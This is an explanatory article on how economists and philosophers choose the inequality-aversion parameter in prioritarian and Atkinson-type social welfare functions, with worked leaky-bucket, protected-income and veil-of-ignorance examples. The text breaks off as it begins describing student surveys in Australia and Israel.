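# Choosing the inequality-aversion parameter in priority-weighted social welfare functions

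## What the inequality-aversion parameter does

A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's incomes or levels of well-being into one score, so that a government or an analyst can rank possible outcomes. Economists use these functions to compare tax systems, put a price on carbon emissions and measure how unequal a country is. The simplest is the utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's well-being, so ten units count the same whether they go to someone thriving or someone miserable. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian rule also adds, but it first passes each person's level of well-being through a curve that flattens as well-being rises.

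In the standard version, the choice of inequality-aversion parameter determines how quickly the curve flattens. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017), a primer from the International Monetary Fund, reports estimates of the parameter from 0.2 to 3 or more. If one person earns five times as much as another, an extra dollar for the poorer person is worth about 1.4 times as much as an extra dollar for the richer one when the parameter is 0.2, and 125 times as much when it is 3.

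### Building the function

In the procedure that *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim, 2022) describes, an analyst lists a number for each person's well-being under each possible outcome of a policy, then applies a rule that ranks the lists. The utilitarian score of a list is w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N. A prioritarian score is g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N), where g always rises but by less and less (it is strictly increasing and strictly concave).

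The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives three conditions that lead to this shape. The first is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which utilitarianism fails: moving well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if none is lost and the gap between them shrinks. The second is separability, which means that people unaffected by a choice do not affect how the options rank. The third is continuity, which means that very small changes in well-being do not overturn a strict ranking. Any ranking that meets all three, depends only on well-being, favours gains and treats people impartially must rank outcomes by the sum of concavely transformed well-being. The conditions hold for every concave g, so they leave the degree of priority open.

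The isoelastic function, which many writers call the Atkinson function after the British economist Anthony Atkinson, fills the gap with one exponent. Take incomes first. Let the weight on a small gain to a person with income x be x^(−η), so that someone with half the income gets 2^η times the weight. Integrating that weight gives each person's contribution to the total, and the score is:

W = Σ xᵢ^(1−η) / (1−η), or W = Σ ln xᵢ when η = 1.

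When η exceeds 1, x^(1−η) falls as income rises, so dividing by 1−η, which is then negative, keeps the contribution rising with income. The function is called "isoelastic" because a 1 percent rise in income lowers the weight by about η percent at every income. Authors write the parameter as ε, η, α or γ, with little consistency. Here it is η when the function applies to income or consumption, and γ when it applies to well-being itself.

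At η = 0 every weight equals 1, so only total income matters. At η = 1 the weight is 1/x, so equal proportional changes in income count equally. Doubling the poorer person's income exactly offsets halving the richer person's.

When η is above 1, there is an upper limit to how much one person can contribute to social welfare. With η = 2, a person with x contributes −1/x, which rises towards zero as x grows but never reaches it. Suppose one person has 1,000 and another has 5,000. If the first person falls below about 833, no gain to the second can make up for the loss. At η = 1, a large enough gain to the second person can always make up for the first person's loss.

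As η rises further, the score depends increasingly on the position of the worst off. At η = 10, a unit of income for the person on 1,000 outweighs nearly ten million units for the person on 5,000. Adler and Treich (2015) note in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* that the ranking approaches leximin in the limit. Leximin compares the worst-off people in two outcomes and considers the second-worst off only to break a tie.

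### The equally distributed equivalent and the Atkinson index

The score W is hard to read. At η = 2 it is a small negative number in no unit that anybody recognises. Atkinson's remedy was to ask what income, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. That income is the equally distributed equivalent. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, writes it as a power mean:

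x_e = [ (1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−η) ]^(1/(1−η)),

which becomes the geometric mean when η = 1. The Atkinson index is 1 − x_e/x̄, where x̄ is mean income. It measures the share of total income that an observer with that η would give up in exchange for perfect equality.

Gaspar and colleagues consider two families, one with an income of $45,000 and one with $5,000, for a mean of $25,000. At η = 0.5, the calculation averages the square roots of the incomes (212.1 and 70.7, giving 141.4) and squares the result to get $20,000. At η = 1, it takes the square root of the incomes' product, which is $15,000. At η = 2, it takes their harmonic mean, which is $9,000.

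| η | Equally distributed equivalent | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 15,000 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 0.64 |
| without limit | 5,000 | 0.80 |

The incomes are the same in every row. An observer with η = 0.5 would let the two families' combined income fall from 50,000 to 40,000 if that made them equal, while one with η = 2 would let it fall to 18,000. A published Atkinson index therefore depends on both the distribution and the value of η that the statistician picked, and the two are easy to confuse.

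The definition also gives a trade-off between mean income and equality. The equally distributed equivalent is mean income times one minus the index, so offsetting a percentage fall in either factor takes roughly the same percentage rise in the other. In Creedy's example, the index rises from 0.25 to 0.30, and mean income has to grow by about 7 percent to leave the observer no less satisfied.

### The leaky bucket

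A thought experiment makes η more concrete. Someone carries money from a rich person to a poor one in a leaky bucket, and we ask how much can leak before the transfer stops being worth making. The leak stands for administrative costs and the weaker incentive to work. Most readers know the example from the American economist Arthur Okun's 1975 version, though Creedy finds the idea already in Atkinson's 1970 paper.

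Let the rich person have income R and the poor person P, and let a small amount t leave the rich person, of which a share s arrives. The loss to the total is t·R^(−η). The gain is s·t·P^(−η). The transfer is worth making when the gain is larger, that is, when

s > (P/R)^η.

With incomes of 5,000 and 1,000, the ratio P/R is 0.2. An observer who would accept a loss of at most 60 percent is indifferent when 40 percent of the transfer arrives, so 0.4 = 0.2^η and η = ln 0.4 / ln 0.2, or about 0.57. An observer with η = 1 needs only 20 cents of each dollar to arrive, so the tolerable loss is 80 percent. With η = 2, 4 cents is enough, and the tolerable loss is 96 percent. Gaspar and colleagues tabulate the tolerable loss for a range of income ratios. The row for η = 1 below comes from the same formula.

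| η | Rich has 2 times as much | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 28% | 37% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 55% | 68% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 2 | 75% | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |

The η implied by a tolerated leak depends on the ratio of the two families' incomes. Okun's own limit was also 60 percent, but he was considering families with incomes of 45,000 and 5,000. For that ratio of nine, the formula gives an η of only 0.42.

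The size of the transfer matters too, because the formula holds only for small amounts. As money moves, the gap closes and each further dollar does less good. If two families have incomes of 45,000 and 5,000, an observer with η = 0.5 accepts a loss of 67 percent on the first dollar transferred. The same observer accepts a loss of only 40 percent on a single transfer that leaves the families equal, with the rich family giving up 25,000 and the poor family receiving 15,000. Somebody who accepts a 60 percent loss on an all-or-nothing transfer that equalises the two incomes has an η of about 0.85, twice the value that the small-transfer formula gives for the same answer. An experimenter who does not specify the size of the transfer may therefore understate η badly.

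### Why this curve became the standard one

The isoelastic curve is preferred to other flattening curves because it is scale invariant. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, proposed an index that stays the same when all incomes rise or fall in the same proportion, and that makes the value judgement explicit as a parameter. Aaberge and co-authors (2017), in a tribute to Atkinson's work, credit the paper with changing how economists think about measuring inequality, and add that Serge-Christophe Kolm had reached similar ideas independently.

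Scale invariance and additivity together determine the formula. Suppose the tolerable leak depends only on the ratio of two incomes, so that it is the same for 1,000 and 5,000 as for 10,000 and 50,000. If w(x) is a person's contribution to the total and w′ is its slope, then w′(tx)/w′(ty) = w′(x)/w′(y) for every positive t. Differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 1 shows that x·w″(x)/w′(x) = y·w″(y)/w′(y) for all x and y, so the expression equals a constant, −η. Integrating once makes the weight w′(x) proportional to x^(−η), and integrating again gives the isoelastic function, up to constants that do not affect any ranking. Gaspar and colleagues give a proof along these lines.

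Conveniently, the ranking of outcomes is the same whether incomes are measured in dollars or yen. Adler and Treich make a more principled argument for this property when the numbers stand for well-being. Two scales that differ only by a multiplying factor agree on every comparison of levels, every comparison of differences and every ratio. A rule that ranked outcomes differently on the two scales would have to depend on some further fact about well-being, and it is hard to see what that fact could be.

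The case for scale invariance is weaker for incomes. The main alternative uses absolute gaps between incomes instead of ratios. *Inequality and welfare*, a paper on the axioms behind such measures, names it after Kolm and Robert Pollak. One function of this kind gives a person with income x the weight e^(−kx). If k is set so that an observer accepts a 60 percent leak in a transfer from someone with 5,000 to someone with 1,000, the observer also accepts a 60 percent leak between 105,000 and 101,000, which seems far too much. An isoelastic observer with η = 0.57 accepts the same leak in the first case but only about 2 percent in the second. However, the isoelastic observer must also accept a 60 percent loss to move money from someone with 5 million to someone with 1 million, because the ratio of incomes is again five to one. Many people who feel strongly about poverty would not agree to that.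 Scale invariance is incompatible with the view that inequality matters most near subsistence and hardly at all among the rich.

Adding up separate contributions is also an assumption, because it makes a person's weight depend on their own income and never on their rank. The Gini index, the most common measure in official statistics, corresponds to a welfare function that weights incomes by rank, with the lowest income getting the most weight. Creedy also points out that not everyone accepts the principle of transfers, under which any rank-preserving transfer from richer to poorer is an improvement. If the richest person gives money to the second richest, the two may together stand further apart from everyone else, and some people would not call that more equal.

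When η is 1 or more, a single person with zero income makes the whole country's equally distributed equivalent income zero, so anyone who works with survey data has to decide how to treat reported zero incomes.

### Two kinds of curvature

The weight x^(−η) can be interpreted in two quite different ways, though the algebra is the same for both. *Inequality and welfare* describes Atkinson's criterion as a sum of identical individual utility functions, which makes it utilitarian. Creedy treats the formula as an independent judge's evaluation and warns that "social welfare" here is not a sum of individual utilities.

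Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture started the modern debate on prioritarianism, distinguished it from utilitarianism in a passage that Adler and Norheim quote. Utilitarians believe that extra resources add less and less to a person's well-being. Prioritarians believe that extra well-being itself matters less morally the more of it a person has. The elasticity of marginal utility, η_u, describes how quickly extra money becomes less beneficial to an individual, and evidence can bear on it. The parameter γ describes how quickly extra well-being loses moral weight, and its value is an ethical judgement.

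One of Parfit's examples, which comes from Thomas Nagel, isolates the effect of γ because its numbers are levels of well-being rather than money. A parent with one healthy child and one sick child can move to the city, where the sick child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In the city the healthy child is at 20 and the sick child at 10. In the suburb they are at 25 and 9. The plain sum favours the suburb by 34 to 30. The isoelastic function with γ = 1 also favours the suburb, since it compares the products, 225 and 200. It favours the city only when γ exceeds about 1.9.

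When the inputs are incomes, both curvatures operate at once. Suppose that income c yields well-being u = c^(1−η_u)/(1−η_u), with η_u below 1, so that zero income means zero well-being. The prioritarian then applies the isoelastic function with parameter γ to u. Up to a constant, the result is c raised to the power (1−η_u)(1−γ). An isoelastic function applied directly to income has the power 1−η. Setting the two equal gives

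η = η_u + γ(1−η_u).

Adler and Treich arrive at the same expression in a problem about saving. A planner divides consumption between two periods, and anything invested in the first grows by a factor of 1+r by the second. Under the best plan, later consumption is (1+r)^(1/η) times earlier consumption. If investment doubles in value and η_u is 0.5, a utilitarian planner sets later consumption at four times earlier consumption, while a planner who also applies γ = 1 sets it at twice.

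A utilitarian sets γ to zero, so η equals η_u. A high η therefore does not make someone a prioritarian. An economist who thinks the benefit of extra money falls quickly as income rises can use η = 2, accept the 96 percent leak, and give no priority to the worse off as such. Someone who thinks well-being rises linearly with income has η_u = 0, so their η reflects only priority for the worse off.

Recovering γ from an estimate of η also requires a good estimate of η_u. If a survey yields an η of 1.2, then γ is 1.4 when η_u is 0.5, 2 when η_u is 0.8, and 3 when η_u is 0.9. As η_u approaches 1, each unit of γ adds less to η, and a small error in η_u causes a larger error in the inferred γ.

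Estimates of η_u usually come from risk aversion. Economists often equate well-being with the utility function that represents a person's choices among gambles. On that assumption, a person's reluctance to gamble with income measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as their income rises. Adler and Treich accept this use but warn against mistaking risk aversion for γ, because risk aversion reflects self-interested preferences, not views about other people. Gaspar and colleagues are stricter and call it inappropriate to use risk-aversion estimates for inequality aversion at all. Both warnings apply to a prioritarian, but a utilitarian who equates well-being with that kind of utility has a reason to disregard the stricter one.

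### The zero point

The formula for η requires η_u to be below 1. At 1 or above, utility falls without limit as income approaches zero, so zero income cannot represent zero well-being. Even when η_u is below 1, utility numbers that come from people's choices have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to everyone's number leaves all comparisons of levels and differences unchanged. It also leaves a utilitarian ranking unchanged, but it can change a prioritarian one. Subtracting 5 from every number in Nagel's case gives 15 and 5 for the city and 20 and 4 for the suburb. Each child gains and loses the same amount as before, but the city now ranks higher once γ passes about 1.2 instead of 1.9.

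Adler and Treich therefore require the prioritarian to choose a level of consumption c₀ that counts as zero well-being, and to measure everyone's well-being as u(c) − u(c₀). With logarithmic utility, where η_u is 1, the weight on a small gain in income becomes (ln c − ln c₀)^(−γ) / c. For incomes of 1,000 and 5,000, a utilitarian gives the poorer person 5 times the weight of the richer one, whatever c₀ is. A prioritarian with γ = 1 gives the poorer person about 8.5 times the weight if c₀ is 100, 17 times if it is 500 and 81 times if it is 900. The tolerable loss from the bucket is 80 percent for the utilitarian, and 88, 94 and almost 99 percent for the prioritarian at these three values of c₀.

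η also varies with income when the zero point c₀ is above zero income. Adler and Treich's formula for the social discount rate (the rate of return that a project must earn to justify its present cost) implies that the combined elasticity under logarithmic utility is 1 + γ/ln(c/c₀). If c₀ is 500 and γ is 1, the elasticity is 2.4 for a person on 1,000 and 1.4 for a person on 5,000. A researcher who assumed a constant η when fitting such an observer's answers would get a different value for each pair of incomes in the questionnaire.

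At the zero point the weight is infinite, whatever γ is, so a person there has absolute priority over everyone who is better off. Below zero, the function is either undefined or no longer prioritarian, depending on γ. Adler and Treich therefore suggest setting the zero at or below the worst level in the outcomes being compared and, for consumption, at or below what a person needs to stay alive. They consider this suggestion debatable, because a zero chosen to suit the worst case may imply strange ratios of well-being between people who are far above it.

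## What ethical principles and thought experiments imply for its value

Derek Parfit gave no figure for how much priority the worse off should get. He wrote that "we must simply use our judgement" to decide how large a benefit to the better off must be to outweigh a benefit to the worse off (quoted in Nebel and Stefánsson 2021, *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*). Several economists have tried to narrow that judgement by proposing a principle about transfers or sacrifices, one that people might accept on its own merits, and working out which values of the parameter are compatible with it.

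Most of these principles concern income or consumption, so they constrain η. A utilitarian can satisfy them with γ at zero. The same algebra constrains γ when the principles are applied to levels of well-being instead.

### Principles about transfers

The Pigou–Dalton principle requires only that η be positive, since any positive η gives more weight to the poorer person. An η of 0.01 satisfies it as well as an η of 10 does.

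Fleurbaey and Michel (2001), in *Transfer principles and inequality aversion, with an application to optimal growth*, studied two principles that are more egalitarian and allow part of the transfer to leak away. Under both, it is an improvement if a richer person gives up some percentage of their income and a poorer person gains the same percentage of theirs, as long as the giver does not end up poorer than the recipient. This requires η to be above 2 if the percentages are of incomes before the transfer, but only at least 1 if they are of incomes afterwards. Dubois (2016), in *A note on the normative content of the Atkinson inequality aversion parameter*, showed that for Atkinson functions these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary.

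The threshold of 1 comes from small transfers. If the poorer person's income P rises by a small proportion p and the richer person's income R falls by the same proportion, the gain is worth p·P^(1−η) and the loss p·R^(1−η), so the gain is larger only when η exceeds 1. The threshold of 2 comes from large transfers. If the richer person's income falls by a third from 100 and the poorer person's rises by a third from 50, both end up with 66.7, and half of what the richer person gave up is lost. That final income is the harmonic mean of 100 and 50, which is also their equally distributed equivalent at η = 2, so an observer with η = 2 is indifferent to the transfer and anyone with a lower η objects. If the percentages refer to final incomes instead, equalising the pair moves 25 from the richer person to the poorer and loses nothing, because both end up with 75 and equal percentages of equal incomes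 are equal amounts.

The appeal of the stronger principle depends on its wording. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, observe that people often think in percentages and may find proportional transfers reasonable. The same people may hesitate over a rule that allows 75 percent of a small transfer to be wasted when the recipient has half the giver's income. Both descriptions correspond to η = 2. When the income gap is wider, the principle looks more contentious even in percentages. For example, a 10 percent transfer between incomes of 5,000 and 1,000 takes 500 and delivers 100. Anyone who objects to losing the other 400 has a reason to reject the principle, and with it the bound it places on η.

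Buchholz and Schumacher (2010) looked for principles in a different setting, where one generation can invest for the next. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2024), in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, summarise the results and apply them to transfers between rich and poor countries. Under one principle, solidarity, the best plan should leave both generations better off if investment becomes more productive. Suppose the earlier generation has 120 to divide between its own consumption and investment. When investments double in value, a planner with η = 0.5 lets the earlier generation consume 40 and the later one 160. When investments triple in value, the same planner cuts the earlier generation to 30 and gives the later one 270, which violates solidarity. With η = 1, the earlier generation consumes 60 in both cases, and with η = 2 its consumption rises from about 70 to 76. Solidarity therefore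 requires an η above 1.

Their other principles require that neither generation envy the other. Taken strictly, this means equal consumption and an infinite η. Buchholz and Schumacher think this is too strict, since the two generations are not in symmetrical positions. A weaker condition based on absolute levels of consumption gives η = 1, and one based on relative levels gives η = 2. In the example with investments that double, the later generation consumes twice as much as the earlier one at η = 1, and about 1.4 times as much at η = 2.

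Del Campo and colleagues find that most of these principles point to an η of at least 1 and that none of the axiomatic studies sets a maximum. Under each transfer principle, some change in favour of the worse off is an improvement, and raising η only makes such changes look better. A maximum has to come from a principle that some benefit to the better off is large enough to justify a loss to the worse off. In *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, Lumer (2005) includes a condition of this kind in his definition of prioritarianism, which requires the rule to disagree with leximin about at least one pair of real options. By his own account, that still admits very radical versions. The no-envy conditions give exact values of η, but only for someone who has already decided which pattern of consumption is right.

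### How much of one person's income is safe

Fleurbaey and Zambrano start with two people who have equal incomes, rather than one rich and one poor. They imagine that Ana and Ben both have income y, and that Ben's income could be raised without limit if Ana lost some of hers. They then ask how much Ana could lose before social welfare falls.

Keeping social welfare constant means that

y₁^(1−η)/(1−η) + y₂^(1−η)/(1−η) = 2·y^(1−η)/(1−η),

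where y₁ is Ana's new income and y₂ is Ben's. When η exceeds 1, the term for Ben shrinks towards zero as his income grows. What remains is y₁^(1−η) = 2·y^(1−η), so Ana's income can never fall below

y₁ = 2^(1/(1−η)) · y.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano call this Ana's protected income. At η = 2, it is half of what she started with. If she and the other person each began with 1,000, their combined score was −1/1,000 − 1/1,000 = −0.002. Once Ana is down to 500, she alone contributes −0.002, so no gain to the other person can make up for her loss. At η = 3, her protected income is about 71 percent of what she started with.

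Ana has no protection when η is 1 or below. At η = 0.5, for example, a planner would take everything she has if that raised Ben's income to slightly more than four times its starting level. Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that 0.5 and 1 are common choices in applied work on inequality, and they think this lack of protection is hard to defend. Anyone who agrees has to choose an η above 1.

The protected share falls as the number of beneficiaries rises. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that the share is 3^(1/(1−η)) with two beneficiaries, and the same steps give (n+1)^(1/(1−η)) with n beneficiaries.

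| η | 1 beneficiary | 2 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% | 11% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 71% | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 32% |

With a million beneficiaries, even η = 3 protects only 0.1 percent of Ana's income. Someone who believes half of it should be protected would choose η = 2 if Ben were the only beneficiary and about 21 if there were a million. No finite η can express the belief that the number of beneficiaries should not matter, because under an additive rule enough small claims always outweigh a large one. The thought experiment gives a good reason to set η above 1, but how far above depends on how many beneficiaries the reader imagines.

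When incomes are unequal at the start, the poorer person keeps a larger share of their own income. If Ana has 1,000 and Ben has 5,000, the floor at η = 2 is 833, as in the earlier example, whichever of them loses income. That is 83 percent of Ana's income and 17 percent of Ben's.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect people to endorse higher values of η in this thought experiment than with the leaky bucket. The bucket draws attention to the money society wastes. People tend to dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so the waste makes them less willing to accept the transfer, which lowers the implied η. In the case of Ana and Ben, the salient loss is Ana's, which raises η. They also suspect that confusing large transfers with small ones lowers many bucket estimates further. They offer all this as a conjecture and recommend that surveys ask both kinds of question. If the conjecture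 is right, loss aversion distorts the two answers in opposite directions, and the argument gives no way to tell which is closer to the person's considered view.

They object to their own result that, at η = 2, someone on 1,000 and someone on 50,000 both keep at least half of their income, because many people would protect a larger share of the smaller income. As an alternative, they replace income y with ln(y/c), where c is a minimum income, and then apply the isoelastic formula. When the exponent is 2, protected income becomes the geometric mean of y and c. If c is 500, the person on 1,000 keeps at least 707, or 71 percent, and the person on 50,000 keeps at least 5,000, or 10 percent. Adler and Treich obtain the same function for a prioritarian who assumes logarithmic utility and sets zero well-being at c. A constant γ applied to well-being can therefore protect a larger share of low incomes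 than of high ones, which a constant η applied to income cannot do.

### Small inequalities and large ones

The isoelastic function protects the worse off because it has a ceiling when its parameter exceeds 1. The philosophers Jacob Nebel and Orri Stefánsson are suspicious of this ceiling. They adapt the economist Matthew Rabin's 2000 argument about risk to show that a mild dislike of small inequalities commits a prioritarian to an extreme dislike of large ones.

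Suppose Ann and Bob both have well-being of 100. An observer would rather leave them equal than let Ann fall by half a unit so that Bob can rise by one, and has the same preference at every other equal starting level. Let v be the moral value of Ann's last half unit, from 99.5 to 100. Bob's step from 100 to 101 must be worth less than v, because the observer rejects the trade. The same preference at 101 means that Bob's next step must be worth less than the half unit from 100.5 to 101. Since additional well-being never has more moral value at a higher level, that half unit is worth at most half of the step from 100 to 101, so Bob's next step is worth less than v/2. The one after it is worth less than v/4, and so on, so his total gain is always worth less than v + v/2 + v/4 + …, which is 2v. If Ann loses one whole unit, the loss is worth at least 2v, because each half unit is worth at least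 v. The observer must therefore refuse to take one unit from Ann, however much Bob would gain.

Nebel and Stefánsson suggest reading a unit as a year of very happy life. The observer then refuses to shorten one life by a year to lengthen another by a million years. Milder refusals also have extreme implications. Someone who refuses at every level to take 0.9 from Ann so that Bob can gain 1 must also refuse to take 8 from her, however much Bob would gain. The difficulty remains even if the preference is limited to people below some level of well-being. An observer who refuses a loss of 0.75 for a gain of 1 at every level up to 100 must prefer a world where everyone has 75 to one where half have 55 and the other half have 1.67 million.

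This version of the argument does not work against an isoelastic function, because no constant γ yields the same preference at every level. An observer needs a γ of about 5.6 to refuse a loss of 0.9 for a gain of 1 when Ann and Bob are at 50, and about 55 when they are at 500. Nebel and Stefánsson therefore give a second version in percentages. Because the isoelastic ranking is scale invariant, an observer who refuses a percentage trade at one level must refuse it at every level. Solving the isoelastic formula for Bob gaining 1 percent gives the following values.

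| Loss to Ann that the observer refuses | Lowest γ that explains the refusal | Share of Ann's well-being that no gain to Bob can justify taking her below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99% | 1.01 | almost zero |
| 0.95% | 5.3 | 85% |
| 0.90% | 11 | 93% |
| 0.75% | 33 | 98% |
| 0.50% | 96 | 99.3% |

The table also shows that the usual values of the parameter imply little aversion to inequality when the stakes are small. With γ = 2, an observer lets Ann lose up to 0.98 percent so that Bob can gain 1 percent. Anyone who uses a γ between 0.2 and 3 has in effect given up the aversion to small inequalities that Nebel and Stefánsson find reasonable. Their argument does not rule out those values, but it does mean that nobody can defend γ = 2 on the ground that it captures ordinary feelings about slight inequalities.

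Utilitarians who dislike unequal wealth because extra money is worth less to people who have more face the same problem. Nebel and Stefánsson consider an observer who, at every level of wealth up to $100,000, would rather keep two people equal than take $500 from one so that the other gains $1,000. If the falling value of extra money explains this preference, the observer must also prefer $75,000 for each person to $67,000 for one and $17 trillion for the other.

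Nebel and Stefánsson list three ways out of the dilemma but find none of them attractive. They are most hopeful about abandoning additive theories altogether, but a replacement is hard to find. A rule that weights people by rank, as the Gini index does, avoids the dilemma for two people. If the worse-off person counts slightly more than twice as much, a loss of L to that person is outweighed by a gain of somewhat more than 2L to the other. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends rules of this kind. In a larger population, however, these rules have even worse implications. Suppose there are 10,000 people and, for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, an observer would refuse in at least some situation to take 0.9 units from the worse-off person so that the better-off one gains 1. That observer must prefer perfect equality to a world where half the population loses 2 units each and the other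 half gains more than 10^229 each.

Another option is to accept the extreme conclusions, but this makes it hard to present prioritarianism as a moderate, reasonable alternative to leximin, as prioritarians usually do. Someone who would not take one year from Ann to give Bob a million years has little ground for calling leximin excessive.

The remaining option is to decide that the feelings about small inequalities are mistaken, perhaps because people carry over attitudes formed about large ones. This is compatible with a positive γ and is easiest for anyone who already uses a value near 1 or 2. Nebel and Stefánsson reply that it weakens the motivation for prioritarianism. If a loss of 0.9 to one person is acceptable whenever an equally well-off person gains 1, they think utilitarianism is more likely to be right.

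### Behind a veil of ignorance

The economist John Harsanyi gave a more direct argument for utilitarianism in the 1950s. In his thought experiment, you choose between societies without knowing who you will be, with an equal chance of being each of the N people in the one you pick. Harsanyi argued that a rational chooser maximizes expected utility, which here is the society's average utility, (1/N)·u₁ + … + (1/N)·u_N. With a fixed population, the society with the highest average utility also has the highest total, so the argument implies that γ is zero.

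The chooser can still strongly dislike unequal incomes, because a strong fear of ending up poor means a high η_u and hence a high η. A follower of Harsanyi will say that a positive γ counts this fear twice, since the utility numbers already include it. *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021) takes up Harsanyi's approach and scales the utilities so that a transfer from a rich population to a poor one always raises welfare. Concern for the poor then affects how utility is measured, and welfare remains a plain sum of utilities. Some surveys ask respondents to choose from behind an imaginary veil, and their answers reflect a mixture of attitudes to risk and to inequality.

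Prioritarians answer that a choice among gambles for one person is a poor model for a conflict between several, because in a gamble the person who risks the loss is also the one who might have won. Voorhoeve's review, *Matthew D. Adler: Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, gives an example from Adler's book in which Arthur has 8 and Bob has 3 in one outcome, while Arthur has 9 and Bob has 2 in the other. Behind the veil the two outcomes are equally good, since the average is 5.5 in both. Adler holds that Bob has the stronger claim to the disputed unit because he is worse off, and that respect for the separateness of persons requires giving his claim more weight. Any positive γ ranks the first outcome higher, so the example supports giving priority to the worse off but doesn't help determine how much.

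Adler also doubts that anyone can perform the thought experiment. He argues that if Zelda took on Arthur's body, memories, beliefs and desires, she would no longer exist, so she cannot ask how good Arthur's life would be for her. Voorhoeve thinks this misdescribes the veil. Zelda can imagine that she has lost her memory and will soon learn that she has been Arthur or Bob all along, which makes sense if having the same body and brain is enough to be the same person. He adds that Adler's conclusion still holds if psychological connections are what matter, because somebody without memories or ordinary preferences has too little in common with Arthur or Bob to care about either in a self-interested way. This point weakens Harsanyi's argument for summing utilities, though a utilitarian may have other arguments.

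One objection to a positive γ is that, when outcomes are uncertain, it can lead a prioritarian to reject a policy that everyone affected would choose. Suppose a safe policy gives Arthur and Bob 0.8 each, while a risky one gives 1 to one of them and 0.62 to the other, with each man equally likely to get the higher amount. Both men would choose the risky policy, since it offers each an expected 0.81. A prioritarian with γ = 1 chooses the safe one, because the product of the two men's levels is higher (0.64 rather than 0.62). Adler accepts this result. The risky policy is certain to leave one man at 1 and the other at 0.62, so a prioritarian planner who knew in advance which man would get which would still choose the safe policy.

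That defence is not available in Voorhoeve's counterexample. Bob has 0.8 whatever happens, and only Arthur faces a risk. He can keep 0.8 or accept equal chances of 1 and 0.8 − λ. The gamble is better for Arthur whenever λ is below 0.2. The prioritarian can't appeal to what a fully informed planner would choose, because that planner would favour the gamble if Arthur were going to win and the safe option if he were going to lose. Yet the prioritarian rejects the gamble for λ above 0.178 if γ is 0.5, above 0.16 if γ is 1, and above 0.133 if γ is 2. A planner with a higher γ therefore overrules people more often about risks that only they bear. This is one of the few arguments against priority that bear on how much priority to give, because someone can accept a little of this interference and still reject a lot.

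### Lumer's exponential function

Lumer rejects the assumption used so far, that one number describes priority at every level of well-being, and concludes that exponential functions fit prioritarian intuitions best. He measures the well-being of a whole life on a scale from 0, which is no better than never having lived, to 1, an extremely good life that few people attain. He holds that the moral weight on a gain should fall smoothly as a life gets better, staying above zero even for the best off and finite even for the worst off. The isoelastic weight violates the last condition because it is infinite at 0.

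An exponential weight e^(−ku) meets all of them. In Lumer's numerical examples, a life at 0.1 has a moral value of 0.269 and a life at 0.5 has a value of 0.813. Those figures fit a curve on which a small gain at the very bottom counts 19 times as much as the same gain at the top, so k is ln 19, or about 2.9. A 1 percent rise in well-being then lowers the weight by about ku percent, so the equivalent of γ is ku. It is about 0.3 for a life at 0.1, 1.5 for a life at 0.5 and 2.9 at the top. If Lumer is right, a researcher looking for a single γ will get different values from different parts of the scale.

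The exponential function's finite weight at the bottom avoids an objection that Nebel and Stefánsson raise against isoelastic functions. If Ann's life is barely worth living, reducing her well-being by some percentage makes almost no difference to her. An observer who uses an exponential function can accept that reduction if it would make Bob's life wonderful, but one who uses an isoelastic function with a high γ will refuse.

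The same feature leaves badly-off people unprotected. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that under an exponential rule a person can lose at most a fixed amount, (ln 2)/k, so someone who starts below that amount can lose everything. On Lumer's curve the amount is about 0.24. If Ana and Ben both have lives at 0.2, the rule favours reducing Ana's to 0 to raise Ben's to 1. An isoelastic rule with γ above 1 never allows that exchange. Nebel and Stefánsson's original argument also applies to exponential functions, because they treat the same absolute trade alike at every level. Suppose that, on a scale of 100 units, an exponential observer refuses to take 0.9 from one person so that an equally well-off person can gain 1. That observer must give a small gain at the bottom about 66,000 times the weight of one at the top, compared with 19 times on Lumer's curve.

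## Leaky-bucket experiments

In 1975, Okun asked readers to imagine five families, one with an income of $45,000 and four with $5,000 each. A proposed tax would take $4,000 from the rich family and share it equally among the others. If nothing leaked, each poor family would get $1,000, and if 10 percent leaked, each would get $900. Okun asked how large the leak could become before readers would oppose the tax. His own limit was 60 percent, which would leave $400 for each poor family.

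Gaspar and colleagues solve for the η at which Okun would be indifferent and get 0.43. This is close to the 0.42 from the small-transfer formula because $400 hardly changes a poor family's income. If the whole $1,600 had gone to a single poor family, the same leakage limit would have implied an η of about 0.46.

Someone with a constant η should tolerate a larger leak when the ratio of the two incomes is higher. Someone who tolerates a leak of up to 60 percent at every ratio has an η of 1.3 when the ratio is two, 0.42 when it is nine and 0.17 when it is 200. A questionnaire with one pair of incomes will always produce a value for η, but testing whether that value holds at other ratios requires several pairs.

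### Students in Australia and Israel

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, put leaky-bucket questions to several groups of students in Australia and Israel. In one version, person R is ten times as rich as person P. A tax takes $1,000 from R, part of the money goes to P, and administrative costs use up the rest. The student says how much has to reach P for the transfer to be worthwhile.

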